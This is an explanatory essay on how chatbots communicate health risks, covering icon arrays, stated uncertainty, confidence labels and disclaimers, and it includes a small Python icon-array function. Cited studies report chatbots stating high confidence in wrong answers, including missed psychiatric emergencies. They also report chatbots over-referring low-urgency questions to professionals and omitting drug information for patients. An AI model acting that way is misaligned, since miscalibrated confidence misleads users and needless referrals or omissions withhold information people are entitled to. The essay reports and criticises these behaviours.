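The table gives the Making Numbers Meaningful review's findings on graphics that show the whole group.

| Reader's task | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Read or remember one risk | Adding an array to a rate helped in some studies and not in others | Insufficient |
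| Pick the larger of two risks | Adding arrays to the numbers may help | Weak |
| Calculate the difference between two risks | Numbers with arrays or bar charts work better than numbers alone | Strong |
| Judge how large a difference is | Adding arrays or bar charts to two risks makes little difference | Moderate |
| Decide whether to act | Two arrays strengthen intentions compared with numbers alone, but bar charts don't | Moderate |
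| Choose a preferred graphic | People like bar charts more than arrays | Strong |

The strongest evidence on comprehension concerns calculation, which readers shouldn't have to do, and the three findings behind that rating come from one research team. A plain table may be better than any picture for looking up exact figures. In two studies, a table of rates led to more accurate answers about how many people were affected than several kinds of graphic did.

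Arrays also have no clear advantage over other graphics for readers with low numeracy. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a review of how to explain the risk of broken bones, recommends arrays of 100 figures and reports lasting benefits even for people with very low numeracy. But *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* notes that there is little evidence that arrays work better than other graphics for this group. It cites a survey of people on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, who understood risks better from bar graphs. Both papers can be right, since the first mainly supports adding an array to numbers and the second compares arrays with other pictures. In *Number Lines Can Be More Effective at Facilitating Adults’ Performance*, Mielicki and colleagues gave college students ratio problems about COVID-19 and found that number lines could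 also help more than arrays.

Icon arrays may still make a risk feel easier to grasp. In *Too Worried to Judge*, an experiment about breast cancer and high blood pressure, people found icons easier to understand than written frequencies, and differences in probability affected their judgements more when they saw icons.

The best evidence that an array can change attitudes to a real risk comes from a vaccine scare. In April 2021, US health agencies recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six cases of a serious clotting condition in about 6.8 million doses. Two days later, Fansher, Adkins and colleagues began testing whether an icon array would have made the announcement less alarming (*Icon arrays reduce concern over COVID-19 vaccine side effects*, 2022). They showed 1,052 people the news with the risk given as a percentage, a ratio or just a count of six cases. Some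 participants also scrolled through an array of one million dots, one of them red.

Participants rated how much the news had put them off the vaccine, on a scale converted to run from 0 (not at all) to 1 (a great deal). The average was 0.53 with the array and 0.66 without it. In a second experiment with 851 people, the averages were 0.52 with the array and 0.63 without it. The wording of the probability had little effect. The array's effect on attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines in general was less consistent.

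Participants rated their attitudes, and the researchers did not track who got vaccinated. About 70% of participants in the first experiment had at least a four-year degree, so the result may not hold for readers with less education. Fansher and colleagues also acknowledge that the red dot may not have mattered, because scrolling past so many dots could have taught people how large a million is.

Evidence about behaviour is scarce. Benda and colleagues include one study that followed patients for three months and found that the type of graphic made no difference to whether they took their medicine or changed their habits. The evidence for the table's rating on intentions is also weaker than it looks, because only four of the eight findings clearly favoured arrays. In two experiments with repeated gambles, where only some risks were worth taking, arrays didn't lead to better choices than percentages.

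### Animated and interactive arrays

The evidence so far gives a chatbot little reason to animate the icons or let the reader change the numbers, even if it can write the code to do so. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* (Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher, 2024) compared such displays with static graphics and numbers. The displays simulated the experience of a risk, demonstrated its randomness, led the reader through the information in steps, or prompted the reader to think about it. Overall, the researchers found no strong evidence that any of these four types improved comprehension, risk perception or health behaviour more than static graphics did. They say that the designs may not work, or that nobody has yet studied the best ones.

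Some interactive or animated displays did worse than a plain array. In one study in the 2025 review, people remembered a risk better from a rate with a static array than from a spinner they could turn or an animated slide show. In another, people were worse at choosing the safest treatment after drawing the risk themselves than after seeing a finished array. Animated arrays with questions to reflect on improved calculation in one study, but a small trial of animation found no benefit. Static graphics also reach readers with older phones or poor connections.

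### When to leave the array out

An icon array is most useful when the reader has to weigh one outcome against another, as the patient deciding about the blood thinner must weigh clots against bleeds.

The traveller with a sore calf needs an instruction instead of an icon array. The traveller's 5% risk is above the 2% threshold for seeing a doctor today, but an array would show 95 white circles and only 5 black ones. Someone could look at that accurate picture and decide to stay at home, because it doesn't show how many black circles justify a visit. LeClerc's students often misjudged the threshold even with an exact percentage, so there is no reason to expect readers to find it in a grid. If the right action is clear, the answer should give the instruction and one number, and leave out the picture.

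An array of 100 or 1,000 icons can't show a risk of one in a million without rounding it to zero or exaggerating it at least a thousandfold. Fansher and colleagues show that an array can help people understand a risk that small, but theirs had a million dots. In a chat window, it is better to write "about 1 in 1 million people" and compare that with the risk of going without the treatment.

How to present the risk also depends on how the answer reaches the reader. A voice assistant can't show an array, but it can mention both parts of the group: "About 5 in 100 people get this side effect, and 95 don't." Screen readers, the programs that read text aloud to blind people, may announce a hundred circles one by one or skip them. The answer should therefore include the same sentence in ordinary text and show the array as an image that the screen reader can pass over. On a phone, two arrays side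 by side may be too wide, and a grid becomes unreadable once its rows wrap. Stacking the arrays solves this for 100 icons, but with 1,000 icons in rows of ten, each array would be 100 rows long and the reader couldn't see both at once.

### Getting the count right

A language model that types an array has to keep track of a hundred nearly identical symbols, and an image generator has to place the same number of figures. Few readers will count them. In the arrays for 3 and 5 in 100, the whole difference is two circles, so a small slip could remove it or double it. Models may differ in how often they miscount, but there is no need to rely on their counting, because a short program can draw the array:

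```python
def icon_array(affected, total=100, per_row=10):
    if not 0 <= affected <= total:
        raise ValueError("affected must be from 0 to total")
    icons = "●" * affected + "○" * (total - affected)
    rows = [icons[i:i + per_row]
            for i in range(0, total, per_row)]
    return "\n".join(" ".join(row) for row in rows)

print(icon_array(3))
print()
print(icon_array(5))
```

The program makes a string with one black circle for each affected member of the group, adds white circles for the rest, and cuts the string into rows. It stops with an error if the number affected is larger than the group or isn't a whole number. The black circles are always together at the top, so two arrays of the same size are easy to compare.

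The chatbot should display the program's output directly, since a model that retypes the array can introduce the mistake the program was meant to prevent. A company can go further by having the model supply only the two numbers. The app then uses those numbers to draw the array and write the label and the sentence for screen readers, so the picture and text always match.

They can still both be wrong. In their second experiment, Fansher and colleagues gave some participants an array that also showed the lives the vaccine would save, as 10,000 green dots in a million. The researchers assumed that 1 in 10 unvaccinated people would catch COVID-19 and that 1 in 100 of those would die. That comes to 1,000 deaths per million, a tenth of the number of green dots. A program given the wrong count would have drawn the same 10,000 dots, so it should also calculate the count from the original figures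 whenever the answer depends on more than one of them.

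## Saying what is uncertain

An answer can be uncertain in several ways at once, and the reader needs to respond differently to each. For example, an array of 100 circles with five in black shows that 5 in 100 people will have a side effect. The array looks the same whether that figure comes from twenty large trials or one small one, and whether or not the chatbot has looked up the right drug.

| What is uncertain | How an answer might put it | What the reader can do |
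|---|---|---|
| Chance: who will have the bad outcome | "About 3 in 100 people who take this drug have a serious bleed, and nobody can predict which ones." | Decide whether the benefit is worth the risk, and learn the signs of a bleed |
| Evidence: how large that chance is | "For people over 80, studies put the risk anywhere from 2 to 9 in 100." | See whether the choice is the same at both ends of the range, and if not, ask a doctor about their own risk |
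| The model's answer: whether it is right | "This assumes your tablets are the 5 mg ones." | Look at the box |

"There is some uncertainty about the risk" could mean any of these. More research can narrow the range for people over 80, but it won't tell a patient whether they will bleed. A reader who mistakes chance for weak evidence may therefore put off a decision, waiting for a certainty that experts will never have. If they mistake the model's doubt for chance, they may live with a mistake that they could have corrected by looking at a box.

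### What readers take confidence to mean

Some chatbots show the model's doubt as a confidence label or percentage. Warren and colleagues asked eight US users aged 16 to 29 what such a figure meant to them. Some thought it was the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the source, and several changed their interpretation during the interview. One woman took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". She also said she would probably skip the sources in a rush. Eight young people can't show how common this reading is, but it gives users a reason not to check, when the label should help them decide when to check.

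The team then tested several indicators on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either correct or wrong, and the wrong labetalol answer gave five times the right starting dose. One group saw no indicator. The other groups saw one of the following:

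- a label for high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons with a sentence that sounded sure or unsure

The indicators made little difference. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high-confidence at 3.77 on average and those marked as low-confidence at 3.62. Trust and overall impressions also differed slightly between some of the indicators, but the ratings were often no different from those of the group that saw no indicator. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator had no significant effect. This is unsurprising, because someone who knows that a dose is wrong doesn't need a label estimating how likely it is to be right. Most readers of real answers never get this correction, so their first impression matters most.

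People trusted the medical answers less than the others whatever the indicator, and confidence seemed to matter less for them. The topic may not be the only reason, since every medical answer ended by telling the reader to consult a health professional. The scepticism was mild. People who saw a confidence indicator rated the accuracy of medical answers 3.6 on average, although about half of them had seen the fivefold dose. Participants didn't have to decide anything, so the experiment can't show whether a label would stop someone from taking the tablets.

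### How much a model's confidence can tell

Clearer labels won't help if the model is nearly always confident. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested each chatbot on 112 invented cases, mostly in March 2026. The chatbots had to choose one of four levels of urgency and rate their confidence. They underestimated the urgency of 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and rated their confidence as high in all 23.

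The chatbots also rated their confidence as high 95.6% of the time overall, although 786 of their choices were wrong, nearly always because they were too urgent. Even if every lower rating had gone to a wrong choice, about 700 wrong choices would still have come with high confidence. Some of these choices are debatable, since pairs of clinicians agreed on the right level only 63% of the time. But a rating that hardly ever changes can't warn readers which choices are likely to be wrong. The chatbots' explanations were more useful because they gave reasons that someone could question. In the missed emergencies, the chatbots often described a severe deterioration and then recommended less than emergency care because the patient was not suicidal or violent.

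Other tests show large differences between models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right. The gap was about 7 percentage points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and 34 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A human tester had a smaller gap than any of the models.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. A reader who checks any answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong would skip the check, because the stated confidence implies a 2% chance of error when the true figure was about 18%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated, though it became mildly overconfident when the researchers buried the evidence it needed. In that harder version of the test, models from six companies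 gave 167 wrong answers and stated more than 80% confidence in 120 of them.

A model's confidence can be badly calibrated and still carry some information. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chance of resolving each of 100 open conjectures in geometry. Its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved about 10% of them. It still tended to give higher estimates to the conjectures it went on to resolve.

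*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports that a single adjustment corrected most of the overconfidence of two open models, but cautions that a low calibration error doesn't make confidence useful. A model that is right 80% of the time and gives 80% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its readers can't tell which answers to doubt. Before a company shows a confidence figure, it should test the figure on the kinds of questions its own readers ask, to check that it is accurate on average and lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

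### Uncertainty and trust in facts

Telling readers that evidence is weak seems to reduce their trust less than writers fear. Writers usually know when their evidence is weak, but this fear may tempt them to hide it. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some people read only an official estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), or read that there was some uncertainty and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

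The vague sentence reduced the average rating of trust in the number from 4.52 to 3.51. The range reduced it only to 4.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all four experiments combined, the range lowered trust in the number slightly, but the vague sentence lowered it more than three times as much. The researchers also tested a range on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. It made the unemployment rate seem less certain, but had no measurable effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians who produced it. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with COVID-19 figures and 10,519 people. A range may have lowered trust in the number slightly, but it did not affect trust in the source.

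Average reactions to ranges hide some disagreement among readers. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25% to 49% of participants across several studies saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

Van der Bles and colleagues found that adding only "estimated" or "around" to a number did not make it seem less certain, so readers probably overlook these words. Halving or doubling the width of a range also made little difference to how uncertain the number seemed, perhaps because people had nothing to compare it with. An answer that gives a range should therefore explain what the range means for the decision, for example "between 3 and 7 in 100, which is high enough to see a doctor today either way."

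These experiments measured trust in statistics that few participants would ever act on. Some loss of trust may also be appropriate, since readers should rely less on uncertain numbers.

### Uncertainty and reliance on AI

What people do with an AI's answer can change when the AI says it is unsure. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment, in which 404 people were asked eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For one group, half of the replies opened with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".

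People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often than people who saw no hedges (75% against 81%) and answered more questions correctly (73% against 64%). But they did no better than people who had no AI, who got 74% right. A third group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but". These had smaller effects, which could be due to chance.

People also explained the system's uncertainty differently depending on the wording. When asked why the system was unsure, 21% of people who saw "I'm not sure" blamed the limits of the AI, compared with 7% of those who saw the impersonal version. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. But a few participants across the two groups thought the system was avoiding liability or trying to seem human, so a writer can't rely on a hedge alone to convey what is in doubt.

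The experiment added hedges to replies at random, regardless of whether the reply was right. "I'm not sure" raised people's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. If these estimates held elsewhere, random hedging would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong on more than about 26% of questions (3.0 / (3.0 + 8.4) = 0.26). For an AI that was wrong 10% of the time, it would lower accuracy by almost 2 points. The estimates are rough and come from an exploratory analysis, but they show why a result from an AI that was wrong half the time doesn't justify hedging every answer from a more accurate one.

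A later experiment with a similar design did not repeat the gain. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* gave 192 people AI answers to medical questions, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw a score for the whole answer, scores for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words. None of these improved accuracy. The shading made people agree with the AI more often (73% against 67%), possibly because the unshaded words looked safe. With scores for each step, people clicked a link on 32% of questions instead of 56%. The scores came from an older model, GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers suspect that overconfidence made them less useful. Still, readers can evidently treat detailed uncertainty information as a substitute for checking.

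Flagging uncertainty in the right places helps readers only if they have a better alternative to the AI's answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which confidence scores made people less likely to accept the AI's doubtful recommendations. Their decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the cases that were hard for the AI.

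### Doubts in a long answer

A long answer may contain dozens of claims, some much shakier than others. U-Lens, a prototype from Tsinghua University in Beijing, picks out the doubtful ones, ranks them, and explains what might be wrong with each and how to check it. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the prototype with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. They asked 18 regular AI users, aged 18 to 26, to prepare AI-written texts for a teammate, checking no more than five items in each.

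People used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on statements that contained no error when they had the simpler labels, compared with 0.13 when they had U-Lens. They also finished sooner with U-Lens, in 22 minutes instead of 29. Their judgements about the checked items were correct 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% without it, but the study was so small that this difference could be chance. One participant explained the problem with the simpler labels: "You say this sentence is low-confidence, but what exactly are you questioning?"

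The narrower focus led some participants to pay less attention to the rest of the text. One said that if U-Lens failed to mark a sentence with an error in it, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Eight of the 18 also complained of too much or overlapping information.

These participants were told to check the text, but most readers of an AI answer won't spend 22 minutes on it. The writer has to rank the doubts for them and keep only those that matter.

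### Which uncertainties to state

The action threshold helps to identify these doubts. As with a chatbot's question to the reader, a doubt matters if the possible risks lie on both sides of the threshold. With the 2% threshold from the calf example, doubt about whether the risk is 1% or 9% matters, but doubt about whether it is 3% or 7% doesn't.

The same comparison applies to uncertainty about the model's own answer. Suppose someone has accidentally taken two tablets and asks a chatbot whether they need urgent help. By the chatbot's estimate, there is a 90% chance that they mean a hay-fever drug, for which the risk of serious harm is 1%, and a 10% chance that they mean a heart drug with a similar name, for which the risk is 30%. The overall risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%, which is above the threshold. "You can wait" would therefore be bad advice, even though the drug is probably the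 hay-fever one. The person could find out which drug it was in seconds by looking at the box.

A chatbot should state an uncertainty if it could change what the reader should do, attach it to the claim it affects, and say what would settle it. For tablets that could be either a heart drug or a hay-fever drug, the answer might be: "Check the name on the box. If it is the heart drug, call a poison centre now. If it is the hay-fever drug, you can wait." The reader learns what the chatbot is unsure of without seeing a confidence score.

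Sometimes readers have to decide before the uncertainty can be resolved. A patient over 80 may have to decide whether to take a blood thinner when studies' estimates of the bleeding risk range from 2 to 9 in 100 and no doctor can narrow that range. If the choice is close, the answer should say that nobody knows the risk more precisely, so that the patient can stop searching and choose based on which outcome worries them more.

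No experiment has tested the whole rule. Kim and colleagues' study suggests that stated doubt can make people more careful, and the U-Lens study suggests that people check more efficiently when they know exactly what is in doubt. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* is a warning about the second part of the rule, because shading the specific words in doubt still made people agree with the AI more. But the shading didn't explain what might be wrong or what to do about it.

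The rule also doesn't help when the model is confident but wrong, and the 120 confident errors show how often that may happen. A company can partly work around this by having the chatbot flag reasons for doubt that it can detect without judging its own reliability, such as two drugs having similar names or a reader asking about eviction without saying where they live.

### The objection that omission is dishonest

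Leaving out the other uncertainties may seem dishonest. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes faithful uncertainty as a form of honesty, in which a model accurately represents what it knows instead of projecting false confidence. Blastland and colleagues also want people who communicate evidence to disclose its uncertainties. By this standard, a writer who knows that the risk is between 3% and 7% but writes "5 in 100" is hiding uncertainty, even if the reader should see a doctor whatever the exact risk.

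The objection is right about false precision. "5 in 100" suggests that researchers know the exact figure, and adding "about" probably does little to correct that impression. "Between 3 and 7 in 100" is only a few words longer and, according to the evidence on ranges, reduces trust very little. The rule therefore needs an exception. An answer shouldn't state a claim more firmly than the evidence allows, even when the uncertainty wouldn't change what the reader does.

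An answer doesn't have to list every doubt. Researchers may disagree about whether clots become more common after four hours in the air or after six, but a traveller who has already landed with one swollen calf doesn't need to hear about it. A full list can also make the important doubt harder to notice. In the U-Lens study, when every sentence had a label, about a third of people's checks were on statements without errors.

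If an answer mentions only a few doubts, readers may assume that everything else is certain. The answer can avoid suggesting this by introducing a doubt as "the main thing that could change this advice", and the chatbot can list the others for anyone who asks. Few readers will ask, but a student writing an essay on blood clots may need to know about the disagreement over flight times, even if a traveller doesn't.

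The writer also has to guess what the reader will do with the answer, and may guess wrong. A range of 10% to 30% doesn't affect the decision of an insured reader with a 2% threshold, but it matters to the uninsured reader whose threshold was about 20%. An uncertainty belongs in the answer if it would change the decision for any sizeable group of likely readers. A company may prefer to leave out doubts that make its product look bad. The writer can check for this by imagining how the reader would react to discovering the omission later. A traveller who learned that the risk had been 3% rather than 7% would still be glad to have seen a doctor, but someone who learned that the chatbot had guessed which tablets they had taken would have good reason to be angry.

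## Using caveats and disclaimers

If a chatbot has guessed which tablets someone took, the line "AI can make mistakes" under the chat is true, but it doesn't prompt the person to check the box. Companies and models add several kinds of caveat to answers, and some give the reader much more to act on than others.

An answer to someone who has a headache after falling and hitting their head could include several kinds of caveat. A generic disclaimer is the same regardless of the answer's content. A statement of the model's limits describes what the model is or can't do, such as "I'm not a doctor" or "I can't examine you". A conditional referral names a sign that should send the reader to a professional, such as "see a doctor if the headache gets worse". An urgent referral tells the reader to go to an emergency department now. A plain referral, such as "talk to a doctor", gives neither a sign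 nor a deadline.

The reader can act on any of the referrals, but the disclaimer and the statement of limits are only warnings to be cautious, and the reader has to work out how.

### How often models warn and refer

Two studies that counted different kinds of warning got seemingly conflicting results on whether models still warn people. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked each model 500 common medical questions three times and searched the replies for statements that the model was not a medical professional. Such statements appeared in 26.3% of replies from 2022 models but only 0.97% of replies from 2025 models. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis (2026) asked four models 227 questions from real patients in July 2025, and 881 of the 908 answers (97%)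 advised consulting a professional.

Both results can be right because the studies counted different sentences. Sharma and her co-authors excluded phrases such as "I suggest you consult your physician", which make up the 97% in the other study. If a model used to write "I'm not a doctor, so please see one" and now writes "Please see a doctor", its rate would fall from 100% to zero by Sharma's count and stay at 100% by the other.

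Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, counted referrals and disclaimers in 35,055 replies about mental health from 41 models. They found that 85% of the replies recommended a professional, while 11% said the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice. When the message came from a patient or a relative, the shares were 95% and 14%. A language model did the counting. In a sample that people also coded, the model found referrals in 85% of replies and the human coders found them in 74%. That difference is sizeable, but much smaller than the gap between referrals and disclaimers.

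The decline in disclaimers is also less consistent than the two headline figures suggest. The 26.3% comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Sharma and colleagues queried the models through programming interfaces, which return only the model's text, so their count excludes any label an app displays around the answer. Later models don't all follow the trend either. In the audit by Flathers and colleagues, for 21 of the 41 models, fewer than 2% of replies included a statement that the model wasn't qualified. But among replies to patients, the share was 40% for Grok 4.6, 91% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, and 4% for Qwen 3.8 Max, a later model from the same developer as Qwen 3.5 Plus. This variation makes the disclaimer look more like a by-product of training than a settled safety policy.

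Even when disclaimers were common, they were often in the wrong places. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health, 13.7% of those about emergencies and 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. The decline in disclaimers since 2022 has therefore changed almost nothing for people asking whether two drugs are safe together.

### What a referral tells the reader

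A referral helps a reader decide only if it appears more often when the reader needs care. In Reis, a doctor and a psychologist judged 40 of the 227 questions to be highly urgent. Each question went to four models, so 160 of the 908 answers (17.6%) concerned an urgent case. In total, 881 answers contained a referral, including at least 721 of the 748 about other cases. Seeing a referral can therefore raise a reader's estimate of the chance that their case is urgent from 17.6% to at most 18.2% (160/881).

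Excluding conditional referrals helps a little. Of the 773 answers with an unconditional referral to a professional, 156 (20.2%) concerned urgent cases.

The models also gave this advice to many people who didn't need it. The raters judged 77 questions to be of low urgency, meaning that self-care or waiting was reasonable. Of the models' 308 answers to these questions, at least 177 (57%) told the reader outright to see a professional. That figure is a minimum because it assumes that all 440 answers to questions of intermediate urgency did the same.

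Urgent referrals were much more informative. The models gave 213 of them, and only 15 (7%) were in answers to low-urgency questions, although those questions accounted for 34% of all answers. When a model tells readers to seek care urgently, they have good reason to think the problem isn't trivial.

However, the models differed in how often they gave urgent referrals. GPT-4o gave only 23, two of them for low-urgency questions, so it gave one for at most 21 of the 40 highly urgent questions. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 87, so at least 47 were for questions that were not highly urgent. If the raters were right, GPT-4o tended to under-triage and Claude Sonnet 4 to over-triage. Some of GPT-4o's omissions may be defensible, because the highest urgency level included cases that needed "timely" rather than immediate care.

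These figures all depend on GPT-4o's classification of the answers. It agreed only moderately to substantially with two doctors who classified a sample. The doctors chose the conditional category more often, so some answers that GPT-4o classified as outright referrals may have been conditional. The four models are also old. But the error would have to be very large for a sentence that appears in 97% of answers to be useful for telling cases apart.

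A referral can also take the place of information. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved only one drug for binge-eating disorder, lisdexamfetamine. When Flathers and colleagues described a case and asked an open question about what to recommend, models suggested the drug in 92% of replies if the case was in a doctor's words and 18% if it was in a patient's. When asked directly about medication, the models recommended it to patients 79% of the time, so a patient had to know to ask. Patients can't prescribe the drug for themselves, but leaving it for a doctor to bring up only helps those who see one. A patient who reads the answer and stops there never learns that a drug for the condition exists, and might have booked an appointment if they had known.

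### Whether warnings change decisions

The most useful experiment on this question measured what people did with wrong advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 US adults to answer two logic questions from the law-school admission test and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again, with a small bonus for being right. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was good or bad. For one group, all the advice ended with the same reminder to verify the information, because the model might not know the person's full circumstances.

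On the logic questions, people who had disagreed with wrong advice rejected it 56% of the time with the disclaimer and 44% without it. This difference is right at the usual cut-off for statistical significance. The disclaimer didn't make people reject good advice too. They accepted correct answers 71% of the time with it and 66% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. On the jars, people with the disclaimer were less likely to adopt a bad estimate outright, but Bo and colleagues found no clear improvement in how well they told good advice from bad.

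Final accuracy didn't improve significantly on either task. Participants had answered only 36% of the logic questions correctly on their own, so many had no better answer to give. The researchers had also asked them not to consult other sources, so a reminder to verify could only make them think again. The same reminder might be more useful to readers at home, who can look things up, although most don't.

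The experiment was also short. Each person saw the disclaimer four times at most, and Bo and colleagues warn that its effect may wear off as people learn to ignore it. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has seen the label under the chat hundreds of times.

Other evidence is mixed. Reis cites three experiments on AI-written science texts, reported in *Always Check Important Information!*, as a sign that disclaimers alone may change little. But Reis also cites an experiment with voice assistants in which people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional.

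In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) tested whether moving the disclaimer helps by asking 52 people to rate short passages of advice with no disclaimer, one in small or bold type at the end, or one in a banner at the top. Position made no significant difference to how much people thought the disclaimer had influenced them. This is weak evidence because the sample was small and the ratings can hardly have measured the disclaimer's influence. People who had seen no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for the banner. A more interesting finding is one participant's comment that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased that person's confidence in it.

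### What a fuller warning adds

A company could replace the one-line label with an explanation of what goes wrong. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 US adults. One group saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chat. The other groups first read a series of cards. Each card described a risk, showed it in a conversation about health, and explained what was wrong with the reply. Some cards covered risks of language models in general, and others covered risks specific to health. Some people also read about how the models work. Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations.

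The cards reduced average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a drop of 0.45 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small to medium. Cards about health-specific risks lowered trust more than cards about general ones, while explaining how the models work had no clear effect. But the cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

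The effects varied with AI literacy, which the researchers measured with two factual questions about language models. Among people who saw only the label, those who knew least trusted AI most and were the most confident about when to rely on it. The cards brought the least informed people's trust and confidence closer to those of better-informed people. Only people with high AI literacy became more confident after reading the cards, and people who don't enjoy effortful thinking became less confident.

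The result may be partly a success, although Zhou and colleagues, who had predicted that the cards would raise confidence, treat it as a shortcoming. If the people who knew least were the most confident, some of their confidence was probably misplaced, and they would be better off without it. But the experiment measured attitudes, not decisions. Nobody had to accept or reject advice, so we can't tell whether people with less trust would have avoided bad answers or ignored good ones. Every group also saw either the label or the cards, so the results don't show whether the label has any effect.

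People's comments suggest why general warnings are hard to use. Many concluded that they should be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. A warning about smoking implies an obvious action, stopping, but a reader warned that a chatbot makes mistakes still doesn't know which answer to doubt or what to do about it. Participants also took 24 minutes on average to finish the study, far longer than anyone will spend on warnings before asking a chatbot about a headache.

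### Where Google puts its warning

In February 2026, the Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews showed no health disclaimer with the first summary (reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*). The disclaimer appeared only if readers clicked "Show more", below all the additional text and in a smaller, lighter font, so readers who were satisfied with the first summary never saw it. It told readers to consult a professional for medical advice or a diagnosis, and that "AI responses may include mistakes".

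Several people quoted in the article argued for a prominent warning. Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies how people use AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that disclaimers interrupt automatic trust. He pointed out that even a more accurate model can give a wrong answer when users misjudge their symptoms or leave out something important. Sonali Sharma, who led the count showing that disclaimers were disappearing, said that a summary at the top of the page reassures people, which discourages them from reading on. Tom Bishop of the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan wanted the disclaimer to come first, in type as large as the rest, so that people would stop and ask themselves whether to check with their medical team.

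Google didn't dispute the disclaimer's placement, but replied that the summaries themselves frequently mention seeking medical attention "when appropriate". This defence has some merit, because advice inside a summary can be tailored to the question, unlike a fixed label. But Google gave no figures showing how often the advice appears or whether it appears in the right cases. A referral that appeared in nearly every summary would be as uninformative to readers as those in Reis.

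The critics are right that a warning hidden behind a button can't make anyone question the summary. More people would see it at the top, at least until they got used to it. Bishop's question, whether this is something to check with a medical team, is a good one, but the reader is the person least able to answer it. The summary could instead say which patients should call their team before acting. Google's layout may also have changed since then, as Schoon reported in *Google is making AI Overviews even bigger on some search queries* (2026) that the summaries had become larger on some searches.

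### Why keep a disclaimer that changes little

The simplest reason to put a short warning under the chat is that it takes no space from the answer, and it may tell new users something they don't know, that a fluent reply can be wrong. Even if it prevented only one bad decision in every 10,000 answers, it would be worth having in a product that answers millions of questions a day. Bo and colleagues give some reason to hope for an effect of that size or larger, at least while the warning is new.

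Disclaimers are also justified because people are entitled to know that the answer comes from a system that makes mistakes, whether or not this changes what they do. Similarly, most shoppers don't read the ingredients on food labels, but few people would want manufacturers to stop listing them.

Companies also have a legal reason to include disclaimers. Reis warns that inconsistent disclaimers may expose developers and users to liability, and notes that regulation hasn't settled who is responsible when a model's advice harms a patient. A company that may have to defend itself in court will want to show that it warned people. The warning may not protect it, and courts in different countries may decide this differently.

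Companies also have a motive to drop disclaimers. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, Pataranutaporn suggests that dropping them may be a way to win trust and increase use as companies compete for customers. This is conjecture, but it is plausible. If companies can gain from either adding or removing a disclaimer, its presence is weak evidence of how much care they have taken over the answers.

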